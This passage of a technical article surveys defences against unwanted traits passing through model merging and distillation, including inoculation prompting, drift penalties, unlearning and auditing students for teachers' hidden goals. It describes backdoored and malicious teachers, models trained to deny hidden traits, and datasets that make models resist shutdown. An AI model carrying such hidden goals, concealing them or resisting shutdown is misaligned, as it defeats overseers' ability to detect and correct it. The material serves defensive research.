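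Averaging should in principle weaken a backdoor too, if only one parent has it. Suppose the trigger raises the log-odds of a harmful answer from −4 to 4 (a probability of 2% to 98%), and this effect shrinks in proportion to the change in the weights. Averaging with one clean parent would then lower the probability to 50%, and with three to 12%. TIES at full strength could leave the probability at 98%, because the clean parents probably did not change the weights that the backdoor depends on. Trimming would help only if the backdoor consisted mainly of small changes.

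Real models don't respond to changes in their weights this neatly, so the calculation is only a guide. Averaging also weakens the skills the developer wanted from the backdoored parent about as much as it weakens the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether the repair worked. It is therefore better to leave out a parent with a suspected backdoor if a clean alternative exists.

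### Choosing the settings and testing each one

Most of the decisions in a merge have a particular risk, which suggests what to test.

| Choice | Main risk | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | One has weak safeguards or a strong bias | Each parent separately, before merging |
| Reference model for the task vectors | Part of the alignment vector disappears | Refusals, compared with the safest parent |
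| Method | TIES keeps a harmful change that only one parent made | A plain average of the same parents |
| Strength | Safety falls before skill reaches its peak | Skill and safety at several strengths |
| Relative size of the task vectors | The largest overwrites the others | The main skill of every parent |
| Negative coefficients | The merge overcorrects | Bias in both directions, and reading and reasoning |

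Strength deserves the most attention, because it had a far larger effect on harmful answers than the method did. Five values between 0.2 and 1.0 are a reasonable start. At each one, the developer should measure the wanted skills, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests and any trait that a parent is known to have. The harmful requests should include some reworded to get past refusals, since a merged model can inherit a weakness that plain requests don't reveal. Someone should also check a sample of long answers for broken text.

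It is better for the developer to set a minimum for safety at the start and choose the most skilful merge that meets it. A developer who picks the most skilful merge first and then checks its safety may already have selected settings that weaken the safeguards. Four methods at five strengths give 20 candidates, and the best score among them is partly luck, so the chosen model needs a second test on new prompts. If no candidate meets the minimum, the developer can drop a parent, try one of the repairs or combine the specialists by distillation instead.

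Any later change to the settings creates a different model, which needs its own tests. With DARE, even repeating the merge with the same settings can produce a different model, because the software drops a new random selection of weight changes each time unless the developer fixes the random seed. The developer should therefore save and release the exact weights that passed the tests instead of running the merge again.

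## Changing the training so that skills pass and traits do not

A developer who can't filter out a trait may still need the teacher's skills. The remaining option is to change how the student learns, by starting from a different base model, adding an instruction to the training prompts or adding a term to the loss. A safeguard that simply slowed all learning would also reduce the trait, so a fair test has to measure the skill too. For either one, the share of the ordinary change that remains under a safeguard is

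$$K = \frac{s_{\text{safeguard}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{ordinary}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

where $s$ is the student's score before training, after ordinary training or after training with the safeguard. A good safeguard has a $K$ near 1 for the skill and near 0 for the trait.

### A student with a different base model

Developers can choose a student with a different base model from the teacher's without knowing what the trait is. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using number sequences from teachers in each family to train students in all three. To give the trait a good chance of passing, the researchers first measured the probability each untrained student assigned to 40,000 sequences under the teacher's trait prompt and under comparison prompts. They then trained the student on the 10,000 sequences whose probability the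 trait prompt raised most.

Students of teachers that favored owls named the owl in 7% to 29% of answers when student and teacher shared a base model, and in 1% to 2% when they did not. With a malicious teacher, Qwen students gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after learning from Qwen and less than 1% of the time after learning from Llama or Gemma. Students with a different base from their teacher still predicted at least 96% of the tokens in their training sequences, so they had learned the visible task.

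For passing on traits, sharing the teacher's pretrained base seems to matter more than sharing its later training. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used teachers made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with a secret habit. When questioned directly, students that started from the same Llama model revealed the habit in 65% of answers on average. The rate was 63% for students from Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same pretrained base but different later training, and 18% for students from Llama 3.1 8B. The 8B model is also much smaller, so its different base may not explain the whole drop.

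Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's protects much less against inherited traits when the training data is ordinary language. Tang and Yen found that an attitude to harm passed between model families through correct answers, and Prasanna and colleagues found that an animal preference passed from Qwen to Llama through filtered chat and mathematics. The student may also learn less skill, because students often learn better from a teacher's probabilities when the two models are closely related.

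### Asking for the trait during training

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer puts an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" before the training examples, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. The student then shows much less of the trait than it would with ordinary training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to use Spanish, the model later answered in all-capitals English 75% of the time under a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Under a plainer neutral prompt the figure was only 35%, so the method did not always separate the capitals from the Spanish cleanly.

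The instruction probably works by making the trait unsurprising to the student. In SFT, the push on a token's logit is the gap between the student's probability for that token and its probability in the training data. If the teacher always writes a Spanish word to which the student gives a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the student's probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The student then has little left to learn about Spanish, but it still has to learn to use capitals.

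A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. The team first taught Qwen to speak German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, with one of several prompts. When the training prompt was generic, the model began speaking German even as Bob. When it was "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the team skipped the first stage, training with "You are Alice" did not keep the German from spreading, because the model had not learned to associate Alice with German.

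### How exactly the prompt must name the trait

Tan and colleagues also tested inoculation against subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal in about 10% of answers before training, and in 25% after training on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher. Every inoculation prompt that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one telling the model to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The numbers may have made the word "owl" more prominent without creating much affection for owls. This would fit the experiments in which students of cat-hating teachers named cats as their favourite.

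A general description in the training prompt can be enough to suppress a broad trait. Fine-tuning on insecure code, on cheating at programming tasks or on odd tastes in art can make a model misaligned in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this misalignment by training with the single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. "You are evil" worked much less well. In another test, the insecure code appeared only in examples with a special trigger. A prompt describing malice that appears "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" neutralised the backdoor, although it didn't name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger were much less effective.

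The inoculated models did about as well on two general knowledge and science tests as models with ordinary fine-tuning. They were slightly more willing to answer harmful requests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Inoculation can have larger side effects when two traits always appear together. In the Spanish experiment with GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model worse at learning to use capitals.

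Inoculation mostly hides a trait rather than removing it. The inoculated models trained on insecure code behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily made them misaligned. "You write insecure code" also did so to some extent, although the training prompts had never used those words. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the finished model with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt as well as ordinary ones.

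### Mathematical skill against an animal preference

Prasanna and colleagues wanted to move skills from a strong model that developers don't trust into a weaker model that they do trust. They compared several safeguards on data that carried both a skill and an unwanted preference. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a system prompt about loving owls, wolves or elephants. The student was Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 16,000 training examples, 60% were everyday requests and 40% olympiad mathematics problems. A keyword filter and a judge model removed answers with any visible sign of the animal.

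| Change to the training | Student names the animal | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers paraphrased | 5% | 53% |

Training repeatedly on fewer examples worked best, along with a precise inoculation prompt. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the result was not due to less training. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them. They are unsure whether this would work for more complicated traits.

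The result fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that more unique data strengthens subliminal learning. However, the preference in their experiment kept growing with 10,000 repeated examples. In the mathematics experiment, the preference rose and then fell when the student made 8 or 16 passes over the smaller datasets. Repetition may therefore protect a student only if the dataset is small enough.

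The team tested inoculation with five prompts: meaningless Latin filler, a general love of animals, "You love Hedwig" (a fictional owl), the animal's name repeated three times, and a short version of the teacher's own prompt. The preference for the animal fell as the prompt identified it more specifically, while mathematical skill hardly changed. A developer who can't name the trait would get little of this benefit.

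Having the student paraphrase the prompts was a weaker safeguard, but it did not reduce the skill and required no knowledge of the trait. Having it paraphrase the teacher's answers removed more of the preference but also more of the skill, because the answers contain the reasoning the student needs and the student tended to shorten long solutions. Replacing 5% to 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own reduced both the preference and the skill, so it offered no advantage.

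This experiment probably makes separating the skill from the trait look easier than it is. The team added the everyday requests because mathematics alone didn't pass on much of the preference. The skill and the trait therefore came largely from different examples, and a developer who knew this could have dropped the everyday requests. The mathematics test also left out problems that the teacher had failed to solve.

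### Liminal training

Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed *liminal training*, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually releases it. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untrained student and $\pi_S$ the current one. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0 by the end of the third. The team computes the penalty on the tokens of the teacher's answers, with a temperature of 2, so the developer doesn't have to know the trait.

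Ignoring the temperature, the two terms together pull the student's probability for each token towards

$$\frac{\pi_T + \lambda\,\pi_0}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the student aims halfway between the teacher and its original self, for useful tokens and trait-carrying tokens alike. Nothing in the formula separates a skill from a trait. If the method favours skills, the reason must lie in how training unfolds, and the team has not identified it.

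The main test used written solutions to school mathematics problems from teacher models that favored a particular animal. Averaged over the team's five models, ordinary training raised the probability of beginning a reply with the animal by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for liminal training. Mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. That gives a $K$ of about 0.97 for the skill and 0.26 for the trait. Llama 3 8B had the largest shortfall in mathematics, gaining 27.5 points with liminal training instead of 34.8.

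A second test used a trait that was visible in the data. GPT-4.1 nano solved the problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned from its answers. The team then asked the student questions in English and compared several schedules for the penalty.

| When the penalty applies | Replies classified as French | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
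| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout, at a constant weight | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Using the penalty only in the first pass preserved the most mathematics while keeping French rare. Starting it late preserved less mathematics and allowed more French, perhaps because the student had already acquired the habit. The percentages for French are averages over the whole training run, so a method that only delayed the trait could look better than it was. With liminal training, however, the average equalled the untrained model's rate, so a large rise at the end is unlikely.

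Liminal training needs an extra pass through the original model at each step. With LoRA, switching the adapter off for this pass avoids keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Liminal training was more consistent than paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the layers. The team also tried to pass on misalignment but couldn't do so reliably, so the results don't show whether liminal training would stop it.

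### Limiting drift in a known direction

A general penalty restricts every change, including useful ones, but a developer who knows the trait can use a narrower penalty that restricts only changes resembling it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* calls its version of this narrower penalty *corridor regularisation*.

Before training, the researchers take a fixed set of questions, with some answers that show the trait and others that don't. They measure how the untrained model's log-probabilities for these answers change between prompts with the trait and neutral prompts. From this they calculate a set of weights $w$ that turns the log-probabilities into one number for the trait. During training, the student's drift is

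$$\delta = w^\top(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})$$

where $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\theta_0}$ are the log-probabilities of the current and untrained student. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\,\delta - h)^2 + \max(0,\,-h-\delta)^2\right]$$

so the student can drift by up to $h$ in either direction without a penalty. The software measures the drift every five training steps.

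A student trained on number sequences from a malicious Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time after ordinary training and 6.5% of the time after training with corridor regularisation. Its accuracy at continuing number sequences was the same with both methods. An ordinary KL penalty of constant strength achieved the same reduction only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by about 12 points. Corridor regularisation also reduced the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% in Qwen and from 17.8% to 0.6% in Llama. In the Llama experiments with animals, it lowered accuracy by about 4 points, even for animals where ordinary training had barely passed on the preference.

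The method can cover several traits if the developer can name them all. When the teacher was both malicious and fond of owls, penalizing both directions reduced misaligned answers from 43% to zero and the owl preference from 21% to under 2%.

The safeguard may be less precise than its formula suggests. In one control, the researchers built a false measure from the same questions but shuffled the animal labels. Limiting drift on this measure reduced the owl preference from 15.4% to 2.6%, close to the 2.0% reached with the correct labels. Limiting drift in a random unrelated direction hardly helped. Much of the benefit may therefore come from holding the student's answers about animals steady in general. If so, the method could help a developer who knows only what subject a trait concerns.

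### Looking for a trait without naming it

STIFLE, the method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, searches for a trait in the weights without needing a description of it. It relies on traits varying less than skills from student to student. A teacher's preference affects everything the teacher writes, so it should change every student in roughly the same way, but summarising news and solving equations require different skills.

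The developer has one teacher produce datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

To see why this works, suppose four datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 along a trait direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along a separate skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so it points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait direction.

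The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and then removed it from that task's weight change $\Delta$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle\Delta, \hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

In every task evaluated, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the animal preference with little or no loss of skill. Much larger values revealed the trait, because at an $\alpha$ of roughly 5 to 8 the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. At still higher values, its text became incoherent.

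The estimate always gives some direction, whether or not the teacher has a trait. That direction might reflect a writing style, or an ability that every task uses equally. Running the same procedure with a teacher known to be clean would show which directions appear even without a trait. STIFLE can estimate a direction before the developer knows what the trait is, but the developer needs a test for the trait to decide how much of the direction to remove.

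The evidence so far comes from one model, rank-8 LoRA, and animal preferences created with the same system prompt in every task. These conditions are close to ideal for the method. A backdoor could violate the method's main assumption, because a trait that appears only under certain conditions might affect some datasets and not others.

### Removing an ability before distillation

Sometimes the developer wants to leave out an ability, such as knowledge of how to make weapons. *Unlearning* methods train a model to stop showing such an ability, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling the model after unlearning makes the removal much more durable.

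Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. Fine-tuning on Korean still restored the bilingual model's Korean quickly, so matching outputs had suppressed the ability without removing it from the weights. A new student with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

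The same thing happened in the more realistic case, where the teacher had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students with random starting weights were much harder to retrain in Korean, or in multiplication and division, than their teachers. How much harder depended on how well the unlearning had worked. One method left the teacher with more of the arithmetic it was meant to lose and less of the arithmetic it was meant to keep than other methods did, and that teacher's student was easier to retrain.

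Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. The student in this method, called UNDO, starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the model after unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. A larger $\alpha$ makes the ability harder to restore but takes longer to repair. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was about as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. In these tests, distillation normally continued until the student had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's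 performance on the wanted ability.

UNDO also made dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore in Gemma 2 2B, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. Other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

This approach requires examples of the unwanted ability, and the experiments did not cover preferences or goals. A student with random starting weights should also be less exposed to subliminal learning, because it does not share a starting point with its teacher. A partly damaged copy of the teacher still has some of the teacher's weights, so it may not be as well protected. If the developer was going to distil the model anyway, unlearning first adds little work.

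### Why some penalties reduce transfer and others increase it

Liminal training and corridor regularisation both limit how much the student changes, and both reduced the transfer of traits. But Feng and colleagues found that low LoRA ranks and penalties on large weight changes strengthened subliminal learning.

A KL penalty can apparently do this too. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. The team selected from an existing dataset the pairs that fitted a prompt about loving owls. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the students' preference for owls, while at 0.02 they barely acquired it.

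The studies may conflict partly because their students differed in how readily they acquired the trait without a penalty. Feng and colleagues added weight penalties to students with LoRA ranks of 128 and 256, which had barely acquired the trait without them. The corridor experiments used rank 8, and Yanagisawa and colleagues used ranks 8 and 64, in settings where ordinary training often passed on the trait. A penalty strong enough to freeze the student must stop all transfer. In a high-rank student, transfer should therefore rise as the penalty gets stronger and eventually fall, and some studies may have measured the rise while others measured the fall.

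The penalties also restrict different things. A penalty on weights favours simple changes, such as a preference for cats, while liminal training penalises changes in the outputs, which contain the signal. In the earlier two-weight model, an equally weighted penalty on changes in the number output would stop the student halfway, with an animal score of 0.05 instead of 0.1. DPO is a less direct comparison, because $\beta$ also rescales the training signal and the student isn't copying a teacher's text.

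The learning rate could also matter. Feng and colleagues tuned it to produce the strongest trait, while the other two teams used a single rate, so those two teams' safeguards have not been tested in the same worst case. The measurements also differ. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers. Yanagisawa and colleagues would have missed this because they counted only replies that began with the animal's name.

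A decisive experiment would apply both kinds of penalty to the same students, at several ranks and with a separately tuned learning rate for each. Until then, a developer can test a planned penalty on a harmless trait by prompting a copy of the teacher to love an animal, using it to generate the same kind of data, and checking whether the preference passes to the student with and without the penalty. A more complicated trait could behave differently.

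### Choosing a safeguard

The choice depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the trait. The table lists an unwanted ability separately because removing one requires different training.

| What the developer knows | What to try first | What to add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait, with a reliable test for it | An inoculation prompt that names it exactly | A limit on drift in its direction | Similar prompts may bring the trait back |
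| An unwanted ability, with examples | Unlearning, then distillation into a student with random weights | UNDO, if that takes too much computation | High computing cost, and some loss of general skill |
| A suspected trait, or only its subject | Drift limits for each likely trait | An early KL penalty, and a broad inoculation prompt | A wrong guess may give little protection |
| Nothing specific, and a free choice of student | A student with a different base model | Fewer unique examples, and paraphrased prompts | Readable clues can still pass between model families |
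| Nothing specific, and a student that must share the teacher's base | An early KL penalty and fewer unique examples | STIFLE, to look for a trait worth testing | Little evidence beyond simple preferences and style |

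## Testing the result and recording its ancestry

None of these safeguards is reliable enough to replace testing the finished model. Testers should prepare before training starts, because if they look only at the finished student, they have nothing to compare it with.

### A test plan

1. Test the teacher, or every parent of a merge, for each trait that would matter in the new model, and note how often it appears.
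2. Fix the controls. One is the student as it was before training. The other is a student that learns in the same way from a neutral teacher's answers to the same prompts. For a merge, the controls are the parents and a second merge that leaves out the suspect parent.
3. Train several students that differ only in their random seed.
4. Give the students and the controls the same ambiguous tasks, in which a capable model could choose any of several actions.
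5. Look inside the student for traits that nobody thought to test.

Having two controls separates the teacher's influence from the general effect of the training:

$$s - s_{\text{before}} = (s - s_{\text{neutral}}) + (s_{\text{neutral}} - s_{\text{before}})$$

$s$ is how often the student shows the trait, and the other two terms are the rates for the untrained student and the neutral teacher's student. In the study by Prasanna and colleagues, one teacher secretly tried to make users emotionally attached to it. When testers pressed each model to name its goal, the untrained student's answers matched this trait 9% of the time. The rate was 16.5% for the neutral teacher's student and 100% for the student of the teacher with the trait. That teacher therefore accounts for 83.5 points of the 91-point rise.

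Ambiguous tasks must let the agent choose whether to act on the trait. An agent that prefers deleting files looks harmless if its instructions forbid deletion, and an ordinary agent looks destructive if deletion is almost the only tool it has. The tester should also run the tasks with and without the system prompt used in training, since some traits appear only when that prompt is present. If a trait appears, the tester can block the agent's usual way of acting on it or make the result worthless, which helps distinguish a habit from something closer to a goal.

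### How many trials and how many training runs

If a model shows a trait in a share $p$ of cases, the probability that $n$ independent trials all come out clean is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that shows the trait in 1% of trials has a $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ chance of not showing it in 300 trials, so 300 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 1%. In general, $n$ clean trials put the rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a model with a 0.1% rate would still show the trait about 1,000 times in a million requests.

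The formula assumes independent trials, and several answers to one question are not independent. If a test has $m$ answers per question and their correlation is $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Prasanna and colleagues asked 50 questions and collected four answers to each. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers would provide as much information as 80 independent ones. Even if none showed the tested trait, that would rule out only rates above about 4%. Writing new questions is usually better than collecting more answers to the old ones.

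Showing that a student is worse than its control takes even more trials. A tester needs about 1,100 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Testing one student, however many times, does not show what the next training run would produce. If three students all test clean, the trait could still appear in as many as 63% of runs, at the same 95% confidence level. With ten clean students, it could still appear in as many as 26%. The three students in the file-deletion experiment ranged from 9% to 60%. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, likewise found that retraining on some datasets did not reproduce the original effect. Judging a recipe therefore requires several seeds, but a developer about to release a particular model should run most of the trials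 on those exact weights.

### Questioning a student to test its teacher

A student can also provide evidence about its teacher. Prasanna and colleagues tested this on 14 models from AuditBench, a collection for practising audits. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has one hidden trait, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit it.

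Each of these teachers answered ordinary chat prompts. For each teacher, the team then trained a student, a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B, on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 20 most likely tokens at each position. The team asked teachers and students the same 50 questions under three system prompts. One question was what makes the model different from other assistants.

| System prompt | Teachers that described their trait | Students that described it |
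|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a name only | 4% | 16% |
| Asks it to be open about a secret goal | 7% | 40% |
| Tells it to state its goal plainly in every answer | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures are biased upward because they are the highest among 35 checkpoints. A statistical adjustment giving the teachers the same advantage would raise their 22% only to about 26%. For some traits, the student's rate rose and then fell during training, so testing should cover the earlier saved checkpoints as well as the final one.

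The trait did not have to be visible in the students' training data. In a text-only version, removing every answer that visibly showed the trait made no significant difference. One teacher became increasingly excitable over a conversation. Single answers cannot show this habit, yet its students described it in more than 80% of their answers. Sharing a base model did matter, since the students built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B described the trait less often than the teachers did.

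The team also gave answers to an auditor model that had not been told what the traits were. From three answers to the most direct prompt, the auditor identified at least the topic of the trait in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with teachers. With 20 answers, the rates were closer, at 87% with students and 80% with teachers. When the auditor had 50 answers and had to describe the trait exactly, it succeeded less often with students (49%) than with teachers (62%). A student's answers may therefore reveal the topic of a trait quickly but still get its details wrong.

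False alarms are a serious problem, because telling a student that it has a hidden goal tends to make it describe one even if it has none. Given 50 answers from the neutral teacher's student, the auditor correctly concluded in only 18% of attempts that there was no hidden trait. It usually reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. An admission is therefore useful evidence only if the student being tested keeps describing the same specific behaviour and the neutral teacher's student does not.

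A student's failure to describe a trait is weaker evidence about its teacher than a description is. When the teachers had learned to deny their traits through a different training method, their students described those traits only 7% of the time. The questions also measured whether a student could describe a trait, not whether it acted on it. The method suits a developer checking its own model that still has an earlier version to use as the student. Someone who can only buy access to a model usually has no earlier version.

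### Turning a dataset's effect into words

All of these tests are easier if the tester knows what to look for. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe a method called SALVE that tries to express the effect of a dataset as a readable prompt. Suppose a teacher wrote answers $y$ to prompts $x$ under a hidden system prompt $s^*$. If the original model reads the same data under another system prompt $s$, its expected loss is

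$$L(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

where $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $H$ does not depend on $s$. The KL divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt explains the data better than the one that produced it. This holds exactly only for unlimited, unfiltered data. In practice, SALVE looks for a good approximation in three steps:

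1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them to predict the dataset, leaving the model's weights alone.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds the description sentence by sentence, each time keeping the versions under which the dataset is most probable.

The search produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One prompt began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other search methods never named the animal, but an earlier method that also puts trained vectors into words named it in 17 of 20 runs.

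SALVE found the animal even in data that barely changed the student trained on it, as happened with two Llama models. A positive result therefore means that the data carries a trait, not that a particular student will acquire it. The developer still shouldn't dismiss it, because the same Llama models did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors.

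The method also worked on real preference data. From 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the team selected the 25,000 that best fitted a prompt about flattery or malice. For nearly all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs gave a prompt from which an auditor model could usually guess the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost never produced such a prompt. However, the recovered prompts can include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in the flattery prompt. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's strongest effect. Every trait in these tests was introduced deliberately, but ordinary training data could easily contain several weak ones.

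### Comparing activations before and after training

A tester who has a model's weights from before and after training can look for a trait without the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of each text. They then identified the words this average most resembled. They also scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerated whatever the model had learned.

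An investigating model received these results and could send five prompts to both versions. It worked out the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 specially trained models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. One of the 33 was a Qwen student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and the investigator identified that preference without prompting the model.

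These were favourable cases because each model was trained on a single narrow theme. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace, and broad chat training left little or none. A distilled assistant usually learns from varied data, so the lack of a clear signal is weak evidence that it inherited no trait. The method should be more useful for a specialist model trained on one kind of material.

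### What a data audit can miss

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) states that neither people nor the strongest models can effectively spot such effects by reading a dataset. Ye and colleagues report slightly more encouraging results. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but each cause one of eight unexpected behaviours in models trained on them. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

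Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of these datasets and tried to pick, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often answered that the model would resist being shut down, which was true of 67% of the datasets. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, it scored 57% and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. Ordinary data should be easier to judge, because the search had favoured datasets with surprising effects, but a real auditor would not have a list of possible answers.

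Running the untrained model on the data and examining its activations does not solve the problem. Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of the animal in the activations of models processing the number sequences. The gradients (the changes to the activations that training would favour) pointed partly towards the animal, but only when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. Even then, the researchers recognised the signal only because they already had a vector for each possible animal.

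*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows that testing the finished student works better for some traits than for others. Madl removed a target word from the training signal, so students were never directly taught to produce it. When the word was the name of a commercial organisation, the students' probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average. Madl then scanned each student's whole vocabulary for the token whose probability was most unusual compared with control students without the trait. With 30 controls to set the threshold, the scan separated affected from unaffected students almost perfectly. The target word was among the top five candidates for every student in one test and for 80% of students in a larger one.

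The scan failed on a conditional behaviour. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, then distilled it on prompts containing such claims, removing words of agreement and correction from the training signal. The student acquired 63% of the effect. The scan detected something unusual, but no single word represented the behaviour, and neutralising the words it flagged had no effect. Madl concludes that for traits like this, developers have to control the teacher and the training process instead of relying on checks of the finished model. To do that, they need to know which model was the teacher.

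### What to write down

An ancestry record should let someone else repeat the tests, or work out which other models to recheck when one has a fault.

| What to record | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The base model and its exact version | Unrelated data passes on traits most easily when teacher and student share one |
| Every teacher, its system prompt, and whether it supplied text or probabilities | Reading the text does not reveal what the probabilities carried |
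| Judges and reward models | They influence the student without writing any of its data |
| Parents of a merge, the method, its strength and the reference model | The same parents can produce a safe merge or an unsafe one |
| The prompts and answers, before and after filtering | Uneven filtering can itself leave a trace of the trait |
| Each filter's instructions and rejection rate | A high rejection rate can point to a biased teacher |
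| LoRA rank, learning rate, amount of data and random seed | A trait that did not pass under one setup may pass under another |
| Controls, test questions and all results, including failed runs | A pass rate means little without the number of attempts |

The record should cover the teachers' teachers where the developer knows them, since a trait can persist for several generations. It should also include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the released weights. Anyone can use the hash to confirm that a copy is the model that passed the tests. The hash changes if even one weight changes, so it can't identify related models.

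### What developers disclose and what they owe

Public records are much less detailed. Hubs such as Hugging Face let uploaders name a model's base model on its model card. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this entry is optional and that no mechanism exists to check it. Mistakes can happen without dishonesty, because an uploader may leave the entry blank or re-upload someone else's model.

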